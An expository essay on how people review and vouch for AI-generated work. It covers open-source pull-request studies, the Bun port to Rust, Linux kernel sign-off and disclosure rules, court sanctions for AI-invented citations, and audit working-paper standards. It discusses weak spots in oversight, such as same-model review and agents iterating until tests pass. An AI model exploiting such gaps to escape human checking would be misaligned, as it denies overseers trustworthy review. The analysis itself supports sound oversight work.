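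The better count depends on what the review is meant to catch. A prompter may well notice a slip in the agent's code, but comparing the code with their own request will not reveal what the request left out, as when the shop's engineer asks for retries without thinking about cards that the bank refuses. The engineer also wants the change merged. A prompter can therefore check the agent's work but cannot review it independently, because an independent reviewer is someone who neither made the work nor directed the AI that made it. If only independent review counts, 25.4% is the right figure.

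Even 65.5% may be too high as a measure of checking, because a person can take part in a discussion without examining the code. According to Rahman and colleagues' summary, Duma and colleagues found that people who responded to AI-generated pull requests were often steering the agent instead of independently reviewing its code.

Projects became much less willing to merge agents' code without any human review. In mid-2025, over 50% of merged agent-authored pull requests had no human review. By February 2026 this had fallen to roughly 12%, close to the steady rate of about 14% for human-authored ones. These rates are lower than those in the table because they give large projects more weight and refer to the end of the period. The median time to merge an agent-authored request also rose, from about 20 minutes in May 2025 to two or three hours. Independent review grew far more slowly, so the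 people who had invoked the agents probably did much of the new reviewing.

Projects that merged agent-authored changes without review also seem to have chosen which ones to let through. They merged 69% of test changes, 41% of refactors and 25% of bug fixes with no human review. The figure for refactors is surprising given the survey, in which AI authorship reduced reviewers' willingness to accept refactors more than any other kind of change. The projects' reviewers may have been less cautious than those who answered the survey, or people may be stricter in a questionnaire than on an ordinary working day.

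### Whether reviewers grow less careful

More changes could get a human review while the reviews get weaker. In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) studied 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025 by 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent-authored pull requests. Approvals rose from 30.1% of reviews in each person's early period to 36.8% in the late period. Between the first and last tenths of people's reviews, the average number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79. Approvals of human-authored changes in the same projects fell over the first half of the year, so the reviewers had not simply become more lenient about everything.

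Yu and colleagues consider three explanations: the reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents deserved more trust, had too much to review, or started approving out of habit. Yu and colleagues favor habit, mainly because the reviewers whose approvals rose most also tended to cut their comments most.

That evidence is limited because better code would also raise approvals and reduce comments, even if reviewers read as carefully as before. All four agents in the detailed analysis were updated during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of whether the code improved. The median time from opening a request to its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5, but this includes time spent waiting in a queue, so it doesn't show whether reviewers became less careful. A project could test for habit by occasionally planting known faults in agent-authored changes and recording how many its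 reviewers catch.

Agarwal and colleagues describe their trend as the opposite of this one, but both can be true. They counted whether anyone reviewed a merged change, whereas Yu and colleagues measured how reviewers' behavior changed as they gained experience. A project may start sending every agent-authored change to a reviewer who gradually reads less of each one. The two periods also barely overlap, since Yu's data end in July 2025, before most of the fall in unreviewed merges.

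Agarwal and colleagues built a causal theory of code review from a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit threads in which practitioners discuss it. Language models labeled the passages, and the researchers worked out the causal links largely by hand, arriving at 26 factors and 67 relationships. In this theory, reviewers read less deeply when there is a lot of code or when it looks polished. Even careful reviewers struggle when no person had a reason for the design, because they have to reconstruct an intention before they can check the code against it.

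Shallow review then adds to comprehension debt, the theory's term for the gap between the code a team has and the code its members understand. That makes the next review harder and probably shallower. Programmers who stop writing code could still acquire what Naur calls a program's theory by reviewing the code closely, but this cycle would take away that chance too.

The theory is a set of hypotheses drawn from practitioners' writing, some of which may have come from language models. Atlassian's experiment supports part of it, since readers of the polished proposal found fewer flaws. But those readers also took longer, which does not fit the idea that polish makes people approve faster.

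### Porting Bun in 11 days

A reviewer can read a change closely only if it is small enough. In May 2026, the programmer Jarred Sumner merged one that added more than a million lines to Bun, a program he created that runs JavaScript outside a web browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how he used many copies of Anthropic's model Claude to translate Bun's 535,496 lines from the programming language Zig into Rust. The translation took 11 days under his supervision, and he estimates that a small team would have needed a year. He discloses that he works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025.

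He wanted to get rid of recurring bugs in which a program uses memory after releasing it or releases the same memory twice. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes.

At 500 lines an hour, one person would need 2,000 hours, about a working year, to read a million lines. Sumner focused his own reading on the process. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, then read the resulting guide and a table of how long the program should keep each piece of data in memory. He tried the process on three files before starting on all 1,448. During the run he read the agents' output for signs of trouble, and when something went wrong he had Claude change the process that generated the code instead of fixing the code by hand.

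Other copies of Claude did the line-by-line review. At least two checked the work of each copy that wrote code, in separate sessions and with instructions to find reasons the code would fail. In the examples Sumner gives, the reviewing copy saw the diff but none of the writer's reasoning, so a persuasive explanation could not sway it. One reviewer found code that asked a library to close a connection later but freed the connection's memory immediately. The library would have kept using that memory and then freed it a second time. The review caught this bug after the code had compiled without an error. However, the writer and reviewer were copies of the same model and may have had the same blind spots.

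The compiler and the tests provided the rest of the checking. Nothing compiled when the agents finished the first translation, and they then worked through about 1,600 compiler errors, according to The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* Bun's existing tests, which make about a million individual checks, are written in TypeScript, so they could run on both the old and new versions. *Bun завершил перенос с Zig на Rust* (2026), a Russian news report on the port, says the new version passed all of them on six platforms before the merge, and the team neither removed nor skipped any. The report adds that about 4% of the new code is in sections marked "unsafe", where Rust's compiler does not enforce all of its memory rules.

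### Whether the tests were enough

The case for relying on tests in a port is strong. The new program should behave as the old one did, and the tests record much of that behavior. They were also written before the port, so they do not repeat the porting agents' misunderstandings, as tests written by those agents might. A person reading a million lines would tire and probably miss a great deal.

A port also keeps much of the human reasoning. Sumner had Claude stay close to the structure of the Zig code, partly so the team could still maintain the result. Someone who knew why the old version handled a case a certain way can probably explain the new version too.

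Andrew Kelley, who created Zig, replied the next day in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* (Kelley, 2026). He asks why the Zig version had so many bugs if the tests can catch everything in a million lines of unreviewed code. Kelley is a party to the dispute, since Bun was a prominent user of Zig and had donated to its foundation. But Sumner's own post supports his point, because it lists memory errors that the team had recently fixed in the Zig version, even though that version had been running the same test suite on every change.

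Kelley's objection defeats the claim that passing the tests shows the code to be sound. It has less force against the claim that the port is about as reliable as the program it replaced, though gaps in the tests that missed old bugs can also miss new ones. The team found 19 regressions, or features that the port broke, and says it has fixed them. The agents also kept working until the tests passed, so passing them is weaker evidence than passing tests the agents had never seen. Sumner reports that two other copies of Claude reviewed every line, so Kelley's word "unreviewed" is fair only if those reviews do not count.

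Experience since the merge favors Sumner. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has used the port since a version released on June 17, and he reports that "barely anyone noticed". Willison (2026), in *Claude Code uses Bun written in Rust now*, found the names of 563 Rust files in his installed copy of Claude Code. The stable version of the port came out on August 20, when Jarred, Ciro and colleagues (2026), in *Bun 1.4*, reported that Bun now passed 1,517 more tests from Node.js, the established program Bun is designed to replace. Because these tests come from another project, they may catch faults that Bun's own tests miss. This is good evidence that the port works in ordinary use, though rare inputs and deliberate attacks could still expose faults.

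New features are harder to check this way because there is no old version to compare them with. Someone has to decide what the program should do, and if an agent writes both the feature and its tests, the tests can pass even if no one has. Bun's developers now face this problem on a large scale. Lockwood (2026), in *How is the Bun Rewrite in Rust Going?*, counted 2,475 open pull requests from the project's bot on July 27, almost twice as many as on July 9. In August, Piirainen, in *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, put the total number of open requests at over 5,000 and quoted Sumner as saying that "most of Bun's PRs come from Claude prompting Claude".

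Both writers are critics of the project, and a long queue may only mean that the team is selective about what it merges. But when Claude prompts Claude, there is no human prompter who could be the author or reviewer, so the first person to judge a change may be whoever decides to merge it.

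## What a sign-off certifies in the Linux kernel and in US courts

Thousands of people contribute changes by email to the Linux kernel, the core of the Linux operating system. The kernel's rules require a named person to vouch for each change before anyone merges it, even if a model wrote every line. US federal courts also require a signature on every filing, and a judge can fine a lawyer who signs without checking. This section uses the kernel to examine what a signature tells a reviewer, and then uses the courts to examine whether the threat of punishment makes signers check.

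### The Developer Certificate of Origin

A kernel developer signs off on a change by adding a "Signed-off-by" line with a name and email address to its description. In doing so, the developer agrees to the Developer Certificate of Origin (DCO), a short text that Linux adopted in 2004 after the company SCO had claimed in court that IBM put SCO's code into Linux. Signers certify one of three things: that they wrote the change at least in part and have the right to release it under the project's license, that it builds on earlier work whose license allows this, or that they received it from someone who had certified the same and have not modified it. They also accept that the record of the contribution stays public. They do not certify that the code works or that they understand it.

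At a summit in late 2025, kernel maintainers, the people who decide what enters each part of the kernel, discussed what to require of AI-assisted changes. According to It's FOSS's *AI Code Gets Approved in the Linux Kernel… But With Strings Attached* (2026), they agreed that a human must be accountable for every change, that purely machine-generated submissions were unwelcome and that submitters should disclose their tools. The developer Sasha Levin offered to write these points down but did not commit to enforcing them.

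The resulting policy, the Linux kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants*, came out with Linux 7.0. It forbids AI agents from adding a Signed-off-by line, on the grounds that only humans can legally certify the DCO. The human submitter must review all the AI-generated code, make sure it complies with the kernel's license, add their own sign-off and take full responsibility. License compliance is hard to check because a model may reproduce code from its training data, and the submitter has no practical way to trace that code's origin.

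A companion document in the Linux kernel documentation, *Kernel Guidelines for Tool-Generated Content*, adds that submitters must understand and be able to defend everything they submit. If they can't, maintainers may reject the work without a detailed review. So the kernel's rules require submitters to be accountable for their work and able to answer questions about it, but the certificate behind the sign-off line covers only origin and rights. A reviewer who sees the line knows that someone has accepted the rules, but has to check separately whether that person followed them.

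### Reading a commit message

Linux 7.0 also introduced a second line, "Assisted-by", which recorded the AI tool, the model version and any specialized analysis programs. Under that rule, the message attached to a change (a commit) might have looked like this invented example:

```
net: examplenic: free receive buffer when setup fails

If setup fails after the driver allocates its receive
buffer, the driver returns without freeing it. Free it.

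Fixes: 1a2b3c4d5e6f ("net: examplenic: add receive support")
Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus sparse
Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz <ana@example.org>
Reviewed-by: Tom Berg <tom@example.org>
Signed-off-by: Mei Tan <mei@example.org>
```

| Line | What it tells a reviewer | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Description | The fault and the intended repair | Whether Ruiz or the model wrote the explanation |
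| Fixes | Which earlier change caused the fault | Whether anyone made the fault happen |
| Assisted-by | Claude and a code checker called sparse played some part | How much Claude generated, and whether Ruiz read it |
| Signed-off-by: Ruiz | She certifies her right to submit the change | Whether she understands or tested it |
| Reviewed-by: Berg | He did a technical review and knows of no remaining problem | How closely he looked |
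| Signed-off-by: Tan | She passed the change on and certifies its origin | Whether she thinks it is a good idea |

Ruiz may have found the leak herself, written the repair and asked Claude to look for mistakes, or she may have typed one sentence and submitted whatever came back. The message would be identical in both cases. Only Berg's line certifies a judgment about the code, and he didn't submit it.

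A kernel maintainer can sign off on a patch without fully endorsing it. In July 2026 Jonathan Corbet, who maintains the kernel's documentation, circulated a patch to shorten the Assisted-by tag. It carried the author's sign-off, three Reviewed-by lines and Corbet's own sign-off. Corbet (2026) wrote in the covering note that he was nervous about applying it because he did not think it was his role to set such policy. His sign-off was still proper because it certified only where the patch had come from.

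Developers in these discussions knew what the tag left out. One suggested adding a comment after it, such as "translate commit message" or "generate some test cases", with a last option for submitters who had generated everything and didn't understand what it did. Brauner (2026), replying, preferred to drop the kernel-wide rule and let each part of the kernel have its own requirements. Konstantin Ryabitsev had already set up his agent to write "LLM [design, codegen, tests]" automatically. From that, Berg would know to question the design as well as the code. But the model then drafts the disclosure too, and the submitter may read it no more carefully than the rest.

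### How far the disclosure rule could be enforced

In March, soon after the policy appeared, Van Assche (2026) pointed out that the kernel's own patch-checking script flagged the tag the policy required. Levin (2026) wrote a fix that made the script accept the tag and check its format. Such a script can detect a missing version number, but not a false statement or a model-written patch that lacks the tag.

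People also disagreed about when the rule applied. In *How should we handle using AI for reviewing commits?*, a developer who had written all the code by hand but quoted a model's concerns in the description wondered whether the rule covered that. The developer saw a big difference between using a model to find a possible fault and using one to create new code, but the same tag applied to both.

In July Layton proposed removing the requirement. He argued that many people did not follow it, that it gave AI companies free advertising and that nobody had explained what the data was for. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior maintainers, objected. In an exchange that Stoakes (2026) quotes, he said he wanted a signal that someone had used an LLM so that he could review the patch accordingly. He added that people who lied about it would bear the blame. Corbet recalled two other purposes for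 recording the exact model. Developers could find the affected commits if a court ruled against a particular model on copyright, or if the model turned out to tend to introduce some kind of security hole. He did not know whether the record would ever prove useful for either purpose.

Corbet thought one of the biggest causes of non-compliance was ignorance of the rule, and reminders could fix that. At least one maintainer was also stripping the tags before applying patches. Contributors' incentive not to disclose AI use is harder to fix. One participant in the July discussion described spending time on first-time contributors' small fixes to draw them into the community, but not bothering when a patch reeks of AI. Someone in the same exchange objected that this penalizes people who disclose, "so obviously they won't".

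According to Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* (2026), the maintainers knew by October that about 10% of the 18,533 commits in Linux 7.3, up to its seventh release candidate, carried the tag, although developers believed that AI use was much more common. Suppose, for illustration, that AI helped with 40% of commits and every tag was honest. Of every 100 commits, 10 would have a tag, and AI would have helped with 30 of the other 90. A missing tag would then lower a reviewer's estimate of the chance that AI was involved only from 40% to 33%. A reviewer who sees a tag would still know that AI was involved, which is probably why Kroah-Hartman found the tag useful in July.

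Maintainers decided to drop the requirement at their summit in Prague on October 8, 2026. Kroah-Hartman now supported the removal. Laurent Pinchart argued that clear expectations about AI remain necessary even if some people ignore them. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, rejected any rule against particular tools and said developers should understand what they are doing whichever tools they use. The current kernel documentation no longer mentions the tag but keeps the ban on AI sign-offs and the submitter's four duties.

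The kernel's guidelines on tool-generated content ask submitters to name their tools, include short prompts or summarize long sessions, mark the affected parts and describe the testing. News reports such as Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026) therefore overstated the change. LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026), a critical blog post, quotes a report that maintainers still want to know how a patch came about and prefer to read it in the cover letter, the email that introduces a set of patches. The letter has room for details that the tag left out. LPAR objects that when serious defects turn up later, nobody will readily be able to tell whether a model wrote the code. That is a real loss, though people can still search for the letters in the mailing list's archive.

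The current documentation also gives AI assistants a procedure for fixing bugs. For any bug that isn't trivial, the assistant should try to produce a reproducer, a small program that makes the fault happen. It must then write a fix, build it, check that it works, and state what it could not build or test. It must never send anything itself. A reviewer can check a reproducer by running it, without relying on the submitter's honesty, so the reproducer requirement should be easier to enforce than disclosure.

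In the same month, Torvalds posted ten patches to speed up many processors reading one file. According to Slashdot's summary, Claude Code wrote the implementation, the tests and the first documentation, and reviewed the code under his direction, while he ran the benchmarks. Other developers then found a race condition, a fault that depends on the timing of simultaneous operations, and raised concerns about how the code freed memory. Torvalds handed further work to Kiryl Shutsemau, who had worked on the same bottleneck before. Expert programmers also introduce race conditions when they write code by hand, so the case isn't evidence that Claude made the patches worse. But independent reviewers still found problems that Torvalds and the model had missed, despite his knowledge of the kernel.

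Some of those reviewers are now models. Posch (2026), in *Linux Kernel Drops AI Tag Requirement, Uses Meta AI For Code Reviews*, describes a review bot called Sashiko and a plan to run several leading models on each patch, partly to weed out false findings. The models may also write and edit commit messages, so the sign-off may be the only line that a person has to write.

### Policies in other open-source projects

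The available counts don't support Posch's claim that most open-source projects have banned or heavily restricted AI contributions. As Rahman and colleagues summarize it, a study by Hora and Robbes found AI policies in only 118 of the 1,000 most-starred GitHub repositories. Most of these policies (78%) let contributors use AI. About 87 projects (74% of those with policies) required a human to take part, and about 60 (51%) required contributors to disclose their use of AI. A later analysis of 281 policies by Hora and colleagues also found that most projects allow some AI use, often with conditions.

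The other projects may still have unwritten habits, and a small difference in stars is weak evidence of how carefully a project reviews code. The figures also describe rules, and practice can fall far short of them, as it has in the kernel. Even willing contributors can comply without telling a reviewer much. In *Bad example?*, a discussion among developers of the Linux distribution Fedora, a package maintainer asks whether to write "generic LLM chatbot" in the tag, because the policy's example does.

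Chen and colleagues studied projects that adopted explicit AI policies and, according to Rahman and colleagues, found that adoption was associated with more disclosure of AI use, richer discussion during review and differences in code quality. This is encouraging, but projects that write a policy may already have more attentive maintainers, or may write one because AI contributions are rising, and either would produce some of the same pattern. Even with more disclosure, most AI use may stay hidden, as it seems to have in the kernel.

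Robles and German found that the reasons projects give include quality, legal risk, maintainers' limited attention, and the need to keep small tasks for newcomers to learn from. A model can write a clean-up patch as well as a newcomer could, but the maintainer who reviews it isn't training anyone.

### A lawyer's signature under Rule 11

A careless kernel submitter risks rejection and a damaged reputation, but a careless US lawyer risks more. Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure requires at least one lawyer, or the party if they have no lawyer, to sign every written motion and similar paper. Whoever presents the paper certifies, after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances", that its legal arguments have a basis in existing law or in a serious argument for changing it, and that its factual claims have evidence behind them or probably will. Unlike the DCO, this certification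 covers the content of the work and the checking behind it.

The Supreme Court said in *Pavelic & LeFlore v. Marvel Entertainment Group* (1989) that a lawyer cannot leave the checking to a trusted subordinate or partner, because a lawyer who signs represents that he "personally has applied his own judgment". The court also held that judges could punish only the signer, not the firm. A 1993 amendment reversed that part, and firms now normally share the responsibility. Judges may order anything from a reprimand to a fine, but no more than it takes to deter the signer and others in a similar position.

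Language models can invent court decisions, with plausible names, dates and quotations. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), the first such case to draw wide attention, Steven Schwartz used ChatGPT to research a brief against an airline. He was not admitted to practice in that federal court, so his colleague Peter LoDuca signed it. LoDuca checked the brief's flow and grammar but did not read the cases it cited, several of which did not exist. Judge Kevin Castel fined the two lawyers and their firm $5,000. He saw nothing improper in using a reliable AI tool, but he faulted them for not checking the cases and for standing by them after the other side questioned them.

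More signatures on a document do not necessarily mean that more people checked it. In *Wadsworth v. Walmart* (2025), a lawyer asked his firm's AI system to add case law to a motion, and eight of the nine cases cited in the motion did not exist. Three lawyers signed the motion, but none of them had looked up the cases, and two had not read the motion at all. The judge fined the lawyer who used the AI system $3,000 and the other two $1,000 each.

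A lawyer can look up a citation in a few minutes and get a clear answer, while deciding whether a kernel patch has a race condition may take days. If some signers skip the citation check even when their own money and license are at stake, a signature on a patch is weak evidence that anyone checked it for race conditions.

### What a count of invented citations can show

The legal researcher Damien Charlotin keeps a public database of court decisions from many countries that deal with AI-invented material in filings. The New York Times put the count at 509 in early November 2025, and courts have issued more since. Many of the cases involve people representing themselves, who also certify their filings under Rule 11 but have no law license to lose.

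In *Johnson v. Dunn*, decided in Alabama in July 2025, a lawyer reviewing a colleague's draft had added citations to invented cases from ChatGPT without checking them. Judge Anna Manasco inferred from the growing number of such incidents that fines and embarrassment were not deterring lawyers. She publicly reprimanded three lawyers, removed them from the case and referred them to the state bar.

Her conclusion may be right, but the count cannot establish it. It depends on how many filings lawyers draft with AI and how often someone catches the mistakes, as well as on how often signers check. In this invented example, lawyers become twice as careful and the count still triples:

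| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Filings drafted with AI | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| Share with an invented citation | 2% | 1% |
| Filings with an invented citation | 200 | 500 |
| Share that courts catch | 50% | 60% |
| Caught cases | 100 | 300 |

A falling count would be just as hard to interpret. Models might be inventing fewer cases, or they might be citing real cases for things those cases do not hold, which an opponent is less likely to notice. The count also leaves out the lawyers who were deterred, those who found an invented case in a draft and deleted it because they feared a fine.

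The caught cases show that some signers don't check even when they are personally liable. To measure how much liability helps, researchers could check every citation in a random sample of filings from before and after a court toughened its penalties, and compare the results with filings from courts that didn't change theirs.

### Two withdrawn court orders

Judges rely on the same kinds of research and drafting as lawyers, but Rule 11 does not apply to their orders. In July 2025, two federal judges withdrew orders after lawyers in the cases found serious errors in them. In October, Senator Chuck Grassley, chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee, asked both judges whether AI was involved, and he published their replies.

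Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey had refused to dismiss a lawsuit by shareholders of the drug company CorMedix. The company's lawyers pointed out that his opinion misstated the outcomes of earlier cases and contained quotations that did not appear in them. In his letter, Neals explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission or telling anyone, against his chambers' policy. Staff had then released a draft by mistake.

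Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi had temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programs in public education. His order misquoted the law and named plaintiffs who were not parties to the case. He replaced it within days, and when the state's lawyers asked for an explanation, he blamed clerical errors. In his October letter, he wrote that a law clerk had used the AI system Perplexity to help draft the order from public information in the case file, and that the court had issued an early draft that had not gone through the usual review, including the citation check.

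By the judges' own accounts, the drafts went out before they were reviewed. The doctors, by contrast, read faulty replies and sent them anyway, so the two failures call for different remedies. The public could not tell that an order had not been reviewed, because each one appeared under a judge's name like any other. The opposing lawyers did the checking that the judges' chambers had skipped, and they had a strong motive because they had just lost.

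Neals replaced his spoken ban on AI research and drafting with a written one for all clerks and interns. They can no longer say they were unaware of the ban, but it does not help a judge recognize a draft that violates it. Wingate now requires a second clerk to review every draft independently before it reaches him, with printed copies of all the cited cases attached. This should catch invented citations, whether or not the first clerk admits to using AI, because there would be no case to print. The printed cases would not have exposed the wrong plaintiffs or the misquoted law. To find those errors, the second clerk would have to compare the draft with the case file and the statute. The review also helps only if staff cannot issue an order without it. Wingate's chambers already had a review process in July, but the draft did not go through it.

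## Financial audit files and a consultancy report drafted with AI

Auditors have to keep much fuller records of who did what than lawyers or kernel developers do. A company's annual accounts come with an opinion from an outside audit firm on whether they present its finances fairly. Investors can read the opinion but not the work behind it, which the firm keeps in an audit file (also called working papers) of memos, schedules, letters and test results. The US rules for these files date from 2004, when the person who signed a memo as its preparer had normally also written it.

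### From preparer to quality reviewer

The preparer is often a junior auditor, who tests invoices or writes a memo and signs it. A manager reads it, sends back questions and signs once they are settled. The engagement partner, who leads the audit, then reviews the most important judgments. Finally, an engagement quality reviewer from outside the team examines those judgments again, and the firm can't issue its opinion until this reviewer agrees. The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board sets the rules for audits of US public companies. Its standard *AS 1220* requires the quality reviewer to be a partner in the firm, someone of equivalent rank there, or someone from outside the firm. The reviewer must also be competent, independent and objective.

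Each person in this chain sees less of the underlying work than the one before. A partner who reads 40 papers out of 600 needs to know whether anyone senior looked at the other 560, and whom to ask about them. The names and dates on each paper show both. They also help later readers, such as a new audit firm or the PCAOB's inspectors, who reviewed parts of 803 audits in 2024.

The PCAOB's supervision standard, *AS 1201*, requires reviewers to evaluate whether the team did and documented the work, whether the work achieved its purpose, and whether the results support the conclusions. The partner can delegate much of this but keeps primary responsibility for the audit. The partner must also personally review enough of the file to determine that the significant judgments were appropriate. How closely to supervise depends partly on the risk of error in the accounts and partly on each team member's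 knowledge, skill and ability.

The PCAOB's *AS 1215* requires the audit file to show that the work was performed, who performed it, who reviewed it and when. The file must also contain enough for "an experienced auditor, having no previous connection with the engagement" to understand the procedures, the evidence and the conclusions. If someone finds a gap after the file is closed, an oral explanation alone is not enough to fill it. Even a preparer who can answer every question about a test needs written evidence of having done it.

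The PCAOB has cut the time firms have to assemble the final audit file after releasing their opinion from 45 days to 14. For firms that reported on more than 100 public companies in 2024, the new limit applies to financial years beginning on or after December 15, 2024. For all other firms, it applies to years beginning on or after December 15, 2025. For calendar-year audits, the larger firms first had to meet it in early 2026, and the smaller firms will in early 2027. The SEC's *Notice of Filing of Proposed Rules on General Responsibilities of the Auditor* (2024) explains that a shorter period leaves less opportunity for improper changes and may let inspections start sooner. After the deadline, auditors may add dated and signed papers but may not remove any.

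An amended AS 1215 takes effect on December 15, 2026, and keeps both the experienced-auditor test and the 14-day limit. QC 1000, a broader standard on how firms manage the quality of their audits, takes effect the same day. The PCAOB (2026) trimmed QC 1000's requirements in September to reduce costs but kept the date.

The shorter deadline does less to stop someone from using AI to fill gaps in the file. Writing a plausible rationale for a judgment that nobody had thought through used to take an afternoon, but a model can do it in a minute.

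### A risk memo with two drafts

Suppose the invented online shop is now a public company. Its auditors must decide where its accounts are most likely to be wrong, because they test those areas more thoroughly. A junior auditor gives the firm's AI tool last year's memo, a description of the shop's sales system and the shop's monthly figures, and asks for a risk assessment memo on sales and refunds.

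The first draft rates refunds as higher risk because they rose from 2% to 3% of sales over the summer. The junior thinks a faulty batch of headphones caused the rise and tells the tool. The second draft rates refunds as lower risk and gives the headphones as the reason in two clear paragraphs. The junior corrects a date, signs the memo on October 10 and closes the session. The manager asks for more detail on sales near the year-end, gets it and signs on October 12.

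In fact the shop's payment code had charged some customers twice, and its staff recorded some of the resulting refunds incorrectly. Because of the lower rating, the auditors test 25 refunds instead of 60. If 4% of all refunds are wrong, reducing the random sample to 25 raises the chance of finding none of the errors from 9% (0.96⁶⁰) to 36% (0.96²⁵).

| What the quality reviewer may want to know | What the file shows |
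|---|---|
| Who prepared and reviewed the memo, and when | The junior on October 10 and the manager on October 12 |
| What the rating rests on | The monthly figures and the explanation about headphones |
| Whether a model drafted the memo | Nothing, unless the firm's own policy calls for it |
| What the junior asked the model to do | Nothing, unless the firm's own policy calls for it |
| Whether any draft gave a different rating | Probably nothing |
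| Whether the junior or the model settled on the lower rating | The junior's name, which is there either way |

The "probably" is there because AS 1215 requires auditors to keep information that contradicts their final conclusions. But this applies to information the auditor has identified about "significant findings or issues", and the lower rating keeps refunds from looking significant. The standard also requires a record when team members disagree about the conclusion on a significant matter. If a second junior had argued for the higher rating, the file might well contain that argument. The tool produced the same argument, but this requirement doesn't cover it because the tool is not a team member.

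A separate rule from the SEC, the US securities regulator, requires auditors to keep a wider range of documents, including emails. When the SEC adopted the rule in 2003, it said auditors generally need not keep superseded drafts unless the drafts contain information that conflicts with the final conclusion on a significant matter. That was sensible when an early draft was mostly an unfinished version of the final one, but in this case the early draft had the better answer.

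This was arguably an ordinary audit failure. The junior had no evidence that headphones explained the rise, and a good manager would have asked for some, whoever wrote the memo. A junior working alone might have made the same mistake. But the manager had less to go on than usual. Under AS 1201, managers should supervise according to each person's ability, and a manager who has read a junior's memos for two years knows where that junior tends to go wrong. A junior's doubts used to show in the memo, but the tool's paragraphs about headphones would read just as confidently if the junior had guessed.

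The existing rules work better on tests than on judgments. When auditors inspect documents, the file must identify which ones, for example by listing check numbers or by recording that the sample began at invoice 452 and included every 40th invoice after it. A reviewer can pull those invoices and see whether the test happened as described. The kernel project's request for a small program that reproduces a bug similarly lets a reviewer check a claim without trusting the submitter's account. The reviewer has no equivalent way to check the sentence that rates refunds as lower risk.

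### How firms use AI and what regulators have said

According to the PCAOB's *Staff Update on Outreach Activities* (2024), some of the larger firms its staff spoke to that year let employees use language models for first drafts of memos but did not allow AI in audit procedures. Some reported that their supervision policies had not changed and that they expected reviewers to apply the same diligence whether or not AI was involved. The same diligence may not be enough, since Atlassian's readers missed more flaws in polished work despite spending longer on it.

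Audit firms have since begun using AI in the audits themselves. In a speech included in the PCAOB's *Fall 2025 SEIAG Advisory Group Meeting* (2025), Christina Ho, then a PCAOB board member, described firms using it to examine every journal entry (the individual records that make up a company's books), where auditors traditionally tested a sample. The *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance factsheet* from the Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the UK's audit regulator, lists current and potential uses, including matching supporting documents to samples and checking the arithmetic in financial statements. Bloomberg Government's *UK Watchdog Issues First Guidance on Generative AI in Audit* (2026) reports that PwC and Deloitte are adopting AI agents for tasks such as analyzing financial statements.

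The FRC has gone furthest in telling firms what to do. Its *Generative and Agentic AI Guidance* (March 2026) covers the risks of these tools and ways to reduce them, with worked examples. The FRC calls it the first such guidance from any audit regulator. The FRC factsheet names four kinds of safeguard: system design, tool certification, staff training and governance, and human review. Each firm judges how much of each it needs.

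It seems right to treat human review as only one safeguard among several, given how many errors reviewers miss in experiments. But a firm that wants to rely more on certification needs to know how well its tools perform. An FRC review in June 2025 found that the six largest UK firms were not formally measuring how automated tools affected audit quality. A reviewer also can't tell from certification whether the junior or the tool decided that refunds were low risk.

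The PCAOB has no standard on AI. Its agenda, *Standard-Setting, Research, and Rulemaking, and Related Activities*, lists technology as a research project. Its staff also plan guidance on how companies and auditors use "super intelligence". *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (Giella, 2026) describes a September 2026 order in which President Trump told federal agencies to use that term in place of AI.

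Individual PCAOB board members have been more specific about who is responsible. In his speech *In the Arena*, George Botic describes the use of AI as "delegated cognition" and insists that AI cannot assume responsibility for the audit opinion. He also points to a November 2025 report by the Dutch regulator, which lists 12 "building blocks" for controlling such tools, including reliable data. The PCAOB's chair, Jim Logothetis, expects AI to make accounting stronger, as Hood (2026) reports in *PCAOB's Logothetis*, but thinks it can do only part of an auditor's job.

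Other standard setters are relying mainly on guidance or broader revisions. The American Institute of CPAs, which sets standards for audits of private US companies, issued a practice aid in October 2026. One half covers AI that the audited company uses, and the other covers AI that the auditor uses (Bacudo, 2026, *AICPA issues two-part AI guidance for financial auditors*). The institute's standards board is considering guidance on generative AI and AI agents, according to Accounting Today's *AICPA Auditing Standards Board plans future projects*. The International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board, whose standards many other countries use, has been revising its rules on audit evidence, partly to account for new technology.

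### Whether the standards need to change

One argument for leaving the standards alone is that the duties are the same whatever tool the team uses. The partner is responsible for the audit, the preparer is responsible for the memo, and the file has to satisfy an experienced outsider. The firms that PCAOB staff interviewed in 2024 did not see the standards as an obstacle to using AI. The Center for Audit Quality recommended more research on technology in its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Standard Setting* (August 2026), but gave priority to other projects, such as fraud and auditor independence.

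Detailed rules could also do harm. CalCPA, the professional body for accountants in California, reports a PCAOB board member's worry that inspectors might "turn over every rock" in the documentation of AI models. An AI check of every journal entry could then take more work to defend than a hand-picked sample, even if it found more errors.

Ho had a similar worry but drew the opposite conclusion. She warned that if the standards leave firms unsure about AI, they may fall back on manual methods that are less effective but easier to judge for compliance. She asked for guidance on validating models, documenting their use and controlling quality. Many others also want the PCAOB to act. Bloomberg Law's *Audit Board Pressed to Redesign Oversight for AI, Fraud Risks* (2026) reports that AI and private equity were the top concerns in dozens of letters to the regulator. CalCPA notes that firms are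 only assuming the old standards permit AI. Recent amendments on analyzing electronic data, which now cover audits of calendar year 2026, do not specifically address AI.

CalCPA also describes inspection reports in which inspectors faulted firms for using AI to flag unusual journal entries without documenting how they had calibrated it or dealt with false alarms. It doesn't name the reports, so it is hard to tell how common this is. If the description is accurate, it slightly favors the existing standards, since inspectors were able to find the problem using them.

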